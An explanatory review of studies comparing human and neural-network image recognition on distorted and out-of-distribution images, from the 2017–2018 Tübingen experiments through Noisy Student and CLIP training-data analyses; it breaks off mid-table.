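# Human and machine vision on out-of-distribution images: which is now more robust?

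## How are people and machines compared on unfamiliar images?

In vision research, robustness is how well recognition accuracy holds up when images are distorted or come from an unfamiliar source. Most people can recognize a dog in a blurred, grainy or badly lit photograph. For years, computer programs that matched people on clear photographs did much worse than people on photographs like these. Since about 2017, vision scientists and computer scientists have measured the difference by giving people and programs the same task and counting correct answers. People did better in the early comparisons. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues then reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that a program called Noisy Student did better than people on average. Which does better now depends on the images, the viewing conditions and the measure.

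### Classifiers and their training images

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its answer. Engineers train a classifier by feeding labelled photographs into a network of adjustable numbers and changing the numbers step by step to reduce the errors, rather than writing recognition rules by hand. Most of the classifiers in these comparisons learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds.

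The classifiers of 2017 and 2018 were convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, which makes global properties of the image easier to use. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text, and it classifies an image by finding the description that fits it best. CLIP is an early vision-language model (VLM). The term also covers systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which take images and text together and answer in text.

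### What makes an image out-of-distribution

Collections of photographs differ in which backgrounds, camera angles and kinds of light are common. Let P(X) be how often each kind of image X appears, and let P(Y|X) be the labelling rule, the probability of label Y given the image. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test images in-distribution when P(X) and P(Y|X) are both the same as in training.

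Their survey distinguishes two departures from this. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model that learned from dogs sitting in front of grass is tested on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and the correct label is still "dog". Under semantic shift, the relation between image and label changes, typically because a new class appears, as when a model that has only the labels "dog" and "cat" is shown a fox.

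In comparisons between people and machines, an out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one whose statistics differ from those of the training images but whose correct label stays the same. This difference is called covariate shift, and comparisons rely on it because accuracy means little if the correct answer is not among the options. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is a recent test built on this definition. The term is also used in work on "OOD detection", which tests whether a system can flag inputs from outside its training distribution, including inputs from new classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) sorts that literature by whether the shift is a covariate shift or the appearance of new classes.

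Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set as well as the image. A noisy photograph is OOD for a network trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, but perhaps not for one trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web.

Unfamiliar images reach a model in several ways:

- An artificial distortion is a controlled change to an existing image, such as noise, blur, low contrast or overlaid shapes.
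- A natural distribution shift comes from collecting ordinary, unmodified photographs in a new way; Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, include ImageNetV2, a repeat of the procedure that produced ImageNet's test images.
- A change of viewpoint presents a familiar object in an unusual pose, such as a chair from below.
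- An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it.

The robustness gap is the difference between human and model accuracy on the same OOD images. Either side can be ahead.

### One trial of the laboratory experiment

The standard way to measure human performance is a psychophysical experiment, a laboratory test that records people's responses to images under controlled conditions. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes its experiment in detail, including the grey of the screen background.

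The participant sits in a dark chamber, chin on a rest, 123 cm from the monitor. A small square appears in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds to hold the gaze. The image then replaces it for 200 milliseconds, covering 3 by 3 degrees of visual angle, or about 6.4 cm wide at that distance. A noise pattern, called a backward mask, immediately follows for 200 milliseconds. Then 16 icons appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the participant clicks one. Five of them show animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five show vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six show household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).

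Participants have no "don't know" button, so they have to guess when unsure. Pure guessing gives an accuracy of 1 in 16, or 6.25%. The last click within the time limit counts as the answer. Trials without a click count as errors and made up 1.91% of trials on average. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds, and no participant sees the same image twice within an experiment.

The image is shown only briefly because a standard classifier processes it in a single feedforward pass, from input to output with no feedback. The human visual cortex has many feedback connections, and people given more time can also move their eyes. But people can identify objects in ordinary images in less than 200 milliseconds, within a single fixation, and many vision scientists think this fast recognition is mainly feedforward. The short exposure limits participants to this fast recognition, and the mask interrupts the processing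 that would otherwise continue after the image disappears.

This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but only approximately, because nobody measures how much feedback still occurs despite the mask. Geirhos and colleagues themselves cite a critical assessment of the idea that fast recognition must be feedforward. Human scores from such trials also reflect only a brief look at each image, and people might do better with more time, as the 2021 team acknowledged.

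An online study can recruit far more people than a laboratory study, but it has little control over screen calibration, viewing distance or attention, and a badly adjusted monitor can change how a low-contrast image looks. The Tübingen group behind the 2018 experiment therefore worked in a laboratory and tested a few observers over many trials each. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues kept the same timing and extended the method to 17 sets of images, with 90 participants and 85,120 trials. They also showed the same images to several people, which the 2018 experiment had not done.

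That collection remains in use. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) both evaluate new models on it, and *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) uses the 2018 trials. Li and colleagues changed the protocol, giving participants 2.5 seconds per image and using a different list of 16 categories.

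### How a 1,000-class model answers a 16-way question

A participant's answer of "dog" can't be compared directly with an ImageNet classifier's answer, because the classifier labels dogs only by breed, such as German shepherd or dalmatian. Few people know a hundred breeds by name, so asking participants to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes wouldn't work. Instead, the classifier's output has to be converted into the broader categories that participants use.

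Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words into broader and narrower groups, to assign 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the 16 everyday categories. To get a model's answer, they ignored the probabilities of the other 773 classes, averaged the probabilities of the classes within each category, and chose the category with the highest average.

A small invented case has "dog" covering four fine classes and "cat" covering two:

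| Category | Probabilities of its fine classes | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Cat | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.120 |

The remaining 0.46 lies on classes outside both categories and isn't counted. The model's answer is "cat" under averaging, but summing would have made it "dog" only because the list has more kinds of dog.

The average follows from Bayes' rule. If every fine class was equally common in training, the probability that the model assigns to a fine class is proportional to the likelihood of the image under that class. If the fine classes within a category are also equally common, the likelihood of the image under "dog" is the mean of its likelihoods under the separate breeds. The experiment shows each of the 16 categories equally often, so each has a prior probability of 1/16, and the category with the highest mean is the most probable.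 Summing the probabilities would instead carry over the proportions of ImageNet, where dogs are very common.

The 2021 team considered retraining the last layer of each network on the 16 categories but decided against it because retraining involves many choices that could bias the result. They cited an appendix of the 2018 paper for the derivation of the average, although that paper's methods section describes a sum. Using a sum may have tilted some of the 2018 answers towards categories with many fine classes, but it could hardly have caused the large differences in accuracy that follow.

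### The first comparisons, 2017 and 2018

By 2015, networks made fewer errors than people on ImageNet's test. Given five guesses per image, a human annotator missed the correct label on 5.1% of images and a leading network on 3.57%. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested whether networks would keep this lead on blurred and noisy images.

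One study recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded the data of one who scored 8% on clean images. Participants had to tell apart ten dog breeds. They had unlimited time and could see example photographs of each breed, and they averaged 92.9% on clean images. Each test image first appeared at its heaviest distortion. If a participant identified the breed correctly, the answer also counted as correct for all the milder levels; otherwise, a milder version appeared later. The study tested three convolutional networks with the same procedure.

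People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but people did much better on distorted ones. People still did better after Dodge and Karam fine-tuned the networks (trained them further) on images with the same type of distortion. Blur hurt people more than noise did, while noise hurt the networks more than blur did.

Unlimited viewing time gave people an obvious advantage. In a second experiment, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight people in a laboratory and showed each image for 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, without a noise mask. The categories were easy, such as elephant and flamingo, and participants got 99.3% of the clean images right. People still greatly outperformed networks trained only on clean images, but fine-tuned networks came close to them except at the heaviest distortions.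 The shorter viewing time may not explain the smaller gap, because the task had changed too, and Dodge and Karam noted that colour alone might be enough to tell some of these animals apart.

Meanwhile the Tübingen group was running the masked, 16-category experiment. The first report, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), draws on 39,680 trials and tests three well-known networks. Its noise experiment lightened or darkened every pixel of grey, low-contrast photographs by a random amount. The table gives accuracy without noise and with moderate noise, which shifted each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

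| | No noise | Moderate noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was 9 points more accurate than people before the noise was added and 31 points less accurate afterward. On eidolons, distortions that imitate the jumbled look of things at the edge of vision, the largest gap was 37 points, with people at 75.3% and the average network at 38.3%. On low-contrast images, people did better than AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but not better than VGG-16.

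If anything, the noise result understates how well people do. The trials mixed all noise levels at random, and Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that people tend to do better when trials with the same noise level are grouped together. The machines' lead on clean colour images is partly due to the limited time people had. People supplied ImageNet's labels, and with training and unlimited time they should match the networks.

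The 2018 paper extended the work to twelve experiments and 82,880 trials, with three to six observers in most experiments, and tested the newer networks ResNet-152 and VGG-19 alongside GoogLeNet. People and networks were about equal on greyscale images and on images with inverted colours. People had a small lead on low contrast and on two manipulations of the image's frequency content, and a larger one on noise, blur, high-pass filtering (which leaves only fine detail), rotation and all three eidolon sets. As images got worse, people kept spreading their answers over all 16 categories, while the networks increasingly chose only a few, with ResNet-152 labelling almost everything a bottle under strong noise.

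Dodge and Karam objected that the first of these studies favoured people, because its networks had never trained on distorted images, whereas people may have seen many. Geirhos and colleagues had already considered this point in that study. They argued that people see fog and snow in everyday life, but hardly anyone can have had much practice with eidolons, and people coped with those too. This is a fair answer for eidolons but a weaker one for blur, which is familiar to anyone who wears glasses.

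To test the objection directly, Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 paper trained copies of one network, ResNet-50, from scratch on distorted images. The networks had 16 output labels, so no conversion was necessary. A network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks had never done this, but they had learned the task from 250 photographs, while the ResNet-50 networks trained on roughly a fifth of ImageNet.

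The skill did not carry over. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person. Yet a network that had trained on one of them scored close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions barely helped: networks that had learned eight kinds and handled all eight well got only 11 to 14% on the noise type left out of their training, where a specialist network exceeded 70%. People scored 45.6% on the same uniform noise. (Nobody ran the salt-and-pepper condition with people.)

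The architecture could cope with heavy noise, so in that sense the human lead did not come from greater capacity. The networks of 2018 could not deal with a distortion they had not been trained on.

### Why the gap mattered

This weakness was a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use a vision system in practice. Cameras produce noisy images in low light and blurred ones when they move, and a faulty transmission can erase part of an image. Engineers can add each of these distortions to the training data once they have thought of it, but they can't anticipate every one. The 2018 paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should recognise what is in front of it through a shower of confetti even if its training images contained no confetti. Geirhos made the same argument for a general audience in *Do machines see like humans?* (2022), using the example of recognising a pedestrian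 on a crosswalk. The human results were somewhat encouraging for engineers because they showed that a single visual system can handle many unfamiliar distortions.

Several studies had reported parallels between the layers of a network and the stages of the visual cortex, and some scientists hoped to use networks as models of how people recognise objects. A good model should make the same mistakes as people. On clean images, people and networks confused similar categories, but their mistakes diverged as noise increased, even when the 2017 team chose noise levels that gave both the same overall accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues conjectured that this happens because people see noise as a layer in front of the object, while networks may treat it as part of the object's texture. They published their human data so that engineers could compare new networks with people and neuroscientists could look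 for the mechanism behind people's advantage.

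## Did Noisy Student really beat people by a large margin?

In the 2021 comparison, Noisy Student recognised about 83% of the images, and people recognised 72 or 73%. This lead of roughly ten points is an average over 17 datasets, and people did better than the models on five of them. Only one other network of the 52 compared scored above people on average, by about a point at most.

### How Noisy Student learns

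Labelled photographs are expensive because somebody has to check each one, while photographs without labels are plentiful. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, found a way to learn from both. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on ImageNet's labelled photographs.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled photographs and keep its answers as "pseudo-labels". A pseudo-label is usually the teacher's full list of probabilities, such as 70% dalmatian and 20% pointer.
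3. Train a second network, the student, on the labelled and pseudo-labelled photographs together, while adding noise. The student is at least as large as the teacher.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

In step 3 the student minimises the sum of two average errors:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ ℓ(ỹⱼ, f(x̃ⱼ))

The first term covers the n photographs x with human labels y, and the second covers the m photographs x̃ with pseudo-labels ỹ. Here f is the student's output under noise, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the label.

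The noise makes the student do more than copy the teacher. The teacher labels a clean photograph, but the student must give the same label to a version with two random edits, so it learns that a shifted or rotated dog is still a dog. Training also adds noise to the student network itself. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, and stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers. The teacher produces labels with both turned off, which makes it behave like an average of many networks, so the student has to match something stronger than a single network.

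The unlabelled photographs came from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images. JFT does have labels, but the team ignored them. A small classifier first guessed a class for every image, and Xie and colleagues kept only images with a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class. They duplicated images where a class had too few. This left 130 million training images, of which 81 million were unique, so the usual description of Noisy Student as a network trained on 300 million images somewhat overstates the number.

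The first teacher had 66 million parameters, and the three rounds of students that followed each had 480 million. The first student reached 87.6% accuracy on ImageNet and the last reached 88.4%, compared with 85.5% for the same large network trained only on labelled images.

Xie and colleagues also ran the final network on three robustness tests. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that were very hard for earlier networks. ImageNet-C applies common corruptions such as blur and fog, and ImageNet-P applies a sequence of small changes to measure how often a network's answer changes.

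| Test | Measure | Best earlier network | Same network, labelled images only | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy (higher is better) | 61.0% | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C | Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 45.7 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P | Mean flip rate (lower is better) | 27.8 | 23.7 | 12.2 |

The last two measures are relative to AlexNet, so a corruption error of 28.3 means that Noisy Student made a little over a quarter as many errors as AlexNet. The results were large improvements over other networks, but Xie and colleagues gave no human score for any of the three tests. Geirhos and colleagues later pointed out that most tests of this kind had no human data, and that nobody could assume people score close to 100% on such difficult images. Noisy Student's 83.7% on ImageNet-A could therefore have been better or worse than a person's score.

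### The 2021 comparison

Geirhos and colleagues supplied the missing human scores, though for different images. Twelve of their 17 datasets reuse the manipulations of the 2018 experiments: greyscale, false colours, low contrast, high-pass filtering, low-pass filtering (blur), phase noise, power equalisation, rotation, uniform noise and three kinds of eidolon. Most of these have several levels of severity. The other five datasets each have a single level:

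- sketches;
- edge drawings, made by filtering a photograph down to its contours;
- silhouettes;
- stylised images, in which the texture of a painting replaces the original texture;
- cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

Four people saw each of the first twelve datasets, and five to ten saw each of the others. Everyone first did 320 practice trials with feedback, all on undistorted images, so nobody trained on the distortions. Participants earned €10 an hour, plus a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

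The 52 models included 24 ordinary convolutional networks, eight self-supervised networks (which learn from images without labels), five adversarially trained networks (which learn from images altered to fool them) and five vision transformers. The other ten were trained on much larger collections than ImageNet: Noisy Student, CLIP, two SWSL models trained on 940 million images, and six models from Google's Big Transfer (BiT) project. OOD accuracy is the share of images recognised correctly, averaged over the conditions in each dataset and then over the datasets.

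| | Training images | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 0.733 |
| People | | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.708 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 1 million | 0.706 |
| SWSL, best version | 940 million | 0.698 |
| BiT, best version | 14 million | 0.694 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 0.559 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 0.434 |

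Geirhos and colleagues plotted the human figure in a chart but left it out of their tables, and the rankings in their benchmark's online repository have no row for people. Two later papers report it. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* gives 0.72 in its results table, and *VFA* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.7304. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from averaging in a different order. Both figures are consistent with the remark by Geirhos and colleagues that the larger ViT-L exceeded people.

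Noisy Student's lead is therefore between 9.9 and 10.9 points, which is fair to call a "large margin". People got 27 or 28 images in a hundred wrong, while Noisy Student got 17 wrong, more than a third fewer.

A single network, Noisy Student, prompted Geirhos and colleagues to ask whether this was "the beginning of a new human-machine gap, this time in favour of machines?" Without Noisy Student, the best machine score in the table would have been roughly level with people's.

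### Where people stayed ahead

Models outperformed people on twelve datasets: greyscale, false colour, contrast, high-pass, phase noise, power equalisation, rotation, uniform noise, the three eidolon sets and the stylised images. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and low-pass filtered images.

In 2018, people were well ahead on noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three kinds of eidolon. By 2021, they still led on only one of these, blur.

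In all five datasets, shape is more useful than texture for identifying the object. Silhouettes and edge drawings have no texture, sketches have little, and blur removes fine texture but leaves the coarse shape. People seem to manage well with shape alone. Cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, test the preference for shape directly. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that, among answers naming one of the two objects, people chose the one that supplied the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

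The benchmark's rule for scoring cue-conflict images favours people. An image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant contains evidence for both answers, but only "cat" counts as correct, so a network that answers "elephant" gets no credit. Since cue conflict is one dataset in 17, the rule can change the overall average by at most 5.9 points, and it probably makes Noisy Student's lead look smaller.

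### How the averaging affects the result

Every dataset has the same weight, which helps whichever side wins more of them. The models won 12 of the 17. How much this helps them depends on the size of the lead on each dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that people had beaten Noisy Student by 5 points on each of their five datasets. To lead by 10 points overall, the network would have needed a lead of about 16 points on each of the other 12. Giving the group of five and the group of 12 equal weight would then cut the network's overall lead to under 6 points, and people would lead only if their five datasets carried more than three quarters of the weight.

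Equal weighting also gives a mild change as much influence as a severe one. Converting a photograph to greyscale hardly affects recognition, yet the greyscale dataset counts as much as all the levels of blur together. Networks already beat people on clear photographs shown for 200 milliseconds, so datasets like this mostly measure an advantage that networks have without any distortion. Including them shifts the average in favour of networks.

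The average also combines mild and severe levels of the same distortion. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, criticise this practice and re-analyse the human data by difficulty. For each condition they compute how far human accuracy falls below its level on undistorted images:

Δ = (mean on distorted images − mean on undistorted images) / spread on undistorted images

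Before averaging, they convert each accuracy p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the scores closer to normally distributed. They measure spread as the standard deviation. A Δ near zero means a condition is easy for people, whatever the image looks like, and a large negative Δ means it is hard.

In seven of the 65 distorted conditions, human accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on undistorted images. Models typically beat people on the easiest images, but people often did better on strongly blurred ones. A single average for blur therefore hides this reversal. For high-pass filtering and low contrast, the ranking of people and models stayed much the same as the images got harder. Xu and colleagues plotted families of convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models, so their curves show a general pattern but not Noisy Student's own score at each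 level.

### The conditions left out

Geirhos and colleagues excluded 32 conditions from the average. Twelve of them are the easiest level of each dataset that has levels, such as full contrast or no rotation. These images are not OOD, so leaving them out was reasonable. But models tend to beat people on such images, so excluding them shifts the average in people's favour.

In the other 20 conditions, nine of them eidolons, people scored below 20% on average. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that comparing a model's errors with those of people who are only guessing is futile. This makes sense for comparing errors, but when comparing accuracy, dropping these conditions could hide part of the network's lead. Guessing alone gives 6.25%, so people could hardly have led by more than 14 points in any of them, while a network that could still recognise the images might have led by 80.

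If the network was guessing too, it would have nearly tied with people in the dropped conditions, so leaving them out makes the average gap look larger, whichever side is ahead. The overall scores don't show whether Noisy Student was guessing in those conditions. But the rule was based only on human scores, and no similar rule removed conditions in which models scored below 0.2 and people did well. On balance, the rule probably favours people.

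The cut-off also excluded conditions in which people were not just guessing. Xu and colleagues found human accuracy significantly above chance in 54 of their 65 conditions, leaving eleven at chance level, so people could still recognise something in roughly nine of the 20 dropped conditions.

The choice of photographs may have somewhat inflated most models' scores. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, the benchmark's photographs come from ImageNet's training set. Networks that learned from ImageNet would have seen the clean originals with their labels, while the participants saw each photograph for the first time and in distorted form. But this can't explain why Noisy Student scored 27 points higher than ResNet-50, which had the same advantage.

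Two other conditions could have affected the human and machine scores. People had only 200 milliseconds to view each image, and a network trained on hundreds of millions of images may have already been exposed to some of the distortions.

### Did a larger input help?

Most networks in the comparison take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that all of them received images of this size, which is true of the image files. But the code for Noisy Student in their appendix enlarges each image to about 507 pixels and then crops it to the central 475, the size at which Noisy Student was trained.

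Enlarging a 224-pixel image adds no detail, and the crop removes about 6% of the width, so Noisy Student had no more information about each image than the other networks or the participants did. Its input did show objects at about the size it was trained on, but so did the other networks' input at 224 pixels.

Some evidence suggests that more real detail would have helped only a little. Xie and colleagues ran Noisy Student on two versions of ImageNet-C, one with 224-pixel images and one with 299-pixel images, and resized both to the network's own input size. Accuracy was 76.5% on the smaller images and 77.8% on the larger, a gain of 1.3 points.

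Results for later models also count against the idea that a larger input helps in general. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists three versions of ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer from Google. The version with a 224-pixel input scored 0.837 on the 17 datasets, the 384-pixel version 0.798 and the 560-pixel version 0.639. The three versions were fine-tuned separately, so input size may not be the only reason for the drop.

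Geirhos and colleagues did not test a 224-pixel Noisy Student on the same datasets, so they did not directly check whether input size explains its lead. Still, a difference in input size is unlikely to account for ten points.

### Data or architecture?

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2018 mainly to larger training sets. Comparisons between models with the same or nearly the same architecture support this. ResNet-50 scored 0.559 after training only on ImageNet's one million images, 0.654 in the BiT version trained on 14 million, and 0.677 in the SWSL version trained on 940 million. Most of the gain came from the first increase.

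To check the pattern across all 52 models, the team fitted a linear regression. It predicts OOD accuracy from three yes-or-no properties: whether the model is a transformer or a convolutional network, whether it trained on more than ImageNet, and whether it learned with or without labels. The final version kept only the properties that improved the fit:

| Predictor of OOD accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|
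| Large training set rather than ImageNet alone | 0.000000005 |
| Transformer rather than convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Interaction of training set and architecture | 0.017 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if there were no real effect. The evidence for an effect of training data is very strong, but there is no evidence that transformers have a general advantage. The interaction means the benefit of more data differed between the two architectures, so architecture still mattered. Together, these predictors explained 58% of the variation in accuracy.

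The paper's main text is confusing here. It mentions a significant effect of transformers in a passage about accuracy, but in the appendix that effect appears only in a second regression, which predicts error consistency (the degree to which a model and people get the same images wrong).

The regression could easily have missed a moderate advantage for transformers, because only twelve of the 52 models had trained on more than ImageNet and only six were transformers. It also treats training on 14 million images the same as training on 940 million. The team noted that the regression model for accuracy did not fit perfectly.

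SWSL had about three times as many images to learn from as Noisy Student but scored 13 points lower, so the amount of data does not explain why Noisy Student did so well. Noisy Student also had a larger network than most, strong noise during training and three rounds of relabelling. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the same large network did far worse without the extra images and the student training, so network size alone was not enough. These results don't separate the effect of the images from that of the noise.

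Most self-supervised networks did no better than ordinary ones. The exceptions were three versions of a method called SimCLR, which did well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images. Ordinary networks trained with SimCLR's image edits did just as well, so the edits explain the improvement. Stronger adversarial training made networks worse at handling random distortions, and rotating images by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy.

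CLIP's good score was harder to explain. To test whether better labels were the reason, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but its robustness did not improve. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 also did poorly. The good score seemed to come from combining CLIP's training method with a transformer, as neither was enough alone.

### Later scores on the same benchmark

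Geirhos and colleagues released their images, human responses and code as a toolbox called *modelvshuman*, and other teams have since added models. ViT-22B took first place in the toolbox's ranking in 2023. It has 22 billion adjustable numbers, about 45 times as many as Noisy Student, and was trained on 4 billion images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) names the 224-pixel version as the most robust of the model's three versions. That version scored 0.837, only 0.008 higher than Noisy Student, which is still second.

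The top score on this benchmark has thus barely moved since 2021, but more models now do better than people. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on about 2 billion captioned images, scored 0.78 in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues report 0.756 for BEiT-V2, a vision transformer that learned partly from CLIP. They also list a smaller OpenCLIP model that scored 0.693 without training on ImageNet, 0.718 after fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0.740 after fine-tuning on about 12,000 classes and then on the 1,000. They report a human average of 0.7304, so only the third version of this model did better than people.

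Changing the wording of the labels can shift a network's score by more than the gap between Noisy Student and people. CLIP's 0.708 comes from averaging 80 phrasings of the description for each category. With the single phrasing "A bad photo of a" followed by the category, Jaini and colleagues measured 0.550 for the same network, slightly below ResNet-50.

Jaini and colleagues also tested programs that generate images from text, including Google's Imagen. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and had Imagen restore it once for each category, guided by a description such as "A bad photo of a dog". They then chose the category whose restoration was closest to the original. Imagen scored 0.706, close to the human score, although it had not been trained to classify and received images of only 64 by 64 pixels. It matched people on blurred images, one of the five datasets where the 2021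 models had done worse, but it was considerably worse than people on rotated and high-pass images, where those models had done better.

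## Do models still win on distortions they have never seen?

Geirhos and colleagues built their 2021 comparison from datasets meant for networks trained only on ImageNet, but Noisy Student, CLIP and several other high-scoring models had trained on far larger collections. Any large collection of web images includes blurred, grainy and badly compressed pictures, as well as sketches and cartoons, so these models may have done well because they had seen similar images in training. In the 2018 experiments, a network trained on a particular distortion easily beat people on it.

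### Distortions that are already on the web

ImageNet-C is the set of common corruptions on which Noisy Student did so well. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of these corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. A model trained on such a collection has probably seen most realistic distortions, so a high score on ImageNet-C may be weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

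Geirhos and colleagues noted this difficulty in 2021, writing that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is blurry for networks trained on large private datasets. They thought CLIP had probably been trained on more greyscale and low-contrast images than an ImageNet network had, but not on many eidolons or cue-conflict images. The objection is therefore weaker for the three eidolon datasets, and models beat people on those too.

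Exposure to distortions in training also has to be fairly specific to help, at least for older networks. In 2018 a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise still scored close to chance on uniform noise. Training on a few million grainy photographs might likewise give a model little help with a particular kind of laboratory noise. Larger models may generalise better from one kind of noise to another, though, so the 2018 result may not apply to them.

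Finding similar images in a training set shows only that a model was exposed to them. To learn whether they caused its high score, researchers have to remove them and retrain the model.

### Removing sketches from CLIP's training data

Researchers in Tübingen did this twice, using LAION-400M to train their own versions of CLIP. Both experiments give their clearest results on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects such as paintings and sculptures.

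In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that about 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled its training images. It recognised 35% of sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

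To measure similarity, the team used a CLIP network to turn each image into a list of numbers, a vector. The similarity s(a, b) of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test image t, the team found its closest match among ImageNet's training images:

s*(t) = the largest s(t, x) over all ImageNet training images x

They then deleted every LAION image y for which s(t, y) was greater than s*(t), so that no remaining training image was closer to a test sketch t than the closest ImageNet image was. If close matches were the main reason for CLIP's success, its accuracy should have fallen to roughly the level of a network trained on ImageNet.

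The starting dataset combined a deduplicated version of LAION with ImageNet's training photographs, for a total of 201 million images. Matching for the test sketches removed 8.3 million of them, about 4%. Each row of the table shows the accuracy of a CLIP model trained from scratch, which chose among many more classes than the 16 used with people.

| Training images | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
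|---|---|---|
| All 201 million | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by only about five points. Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts accuracy on sketches quite well. A network as accurate on photographs as this CLIP model would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches, but the pruned model recognised 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main factor, and that the scale and diversity of the data help CLIP learn features that generalise.

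They also pointed out a gap in the design, because the rule deleted a sketch of a dog if it was too close to a test sketch of a dog but left in sketches of other animals and objects. To remove a whole style, they would have needed a classifier that recognised it almost perfectly, and they doubted that anyone could define a style's limits, such as whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

A year later, an overlapping team built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. They called an image natural if it kept fine texture and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, with a third label for mixtures and unclear cases. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, then set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the validation images a classifier accepted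 belonged to the chosen type.

By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions. The share was still at least 6.4% in the training set pruned for all six tests in the 2023 experiment, so the pruning had left most of the renditions in place.

The 2024 team then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on the same number of images, including renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some of the supposed drawings were photographs. The accuracies are averages over five natural and seven rendition test sets.

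| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
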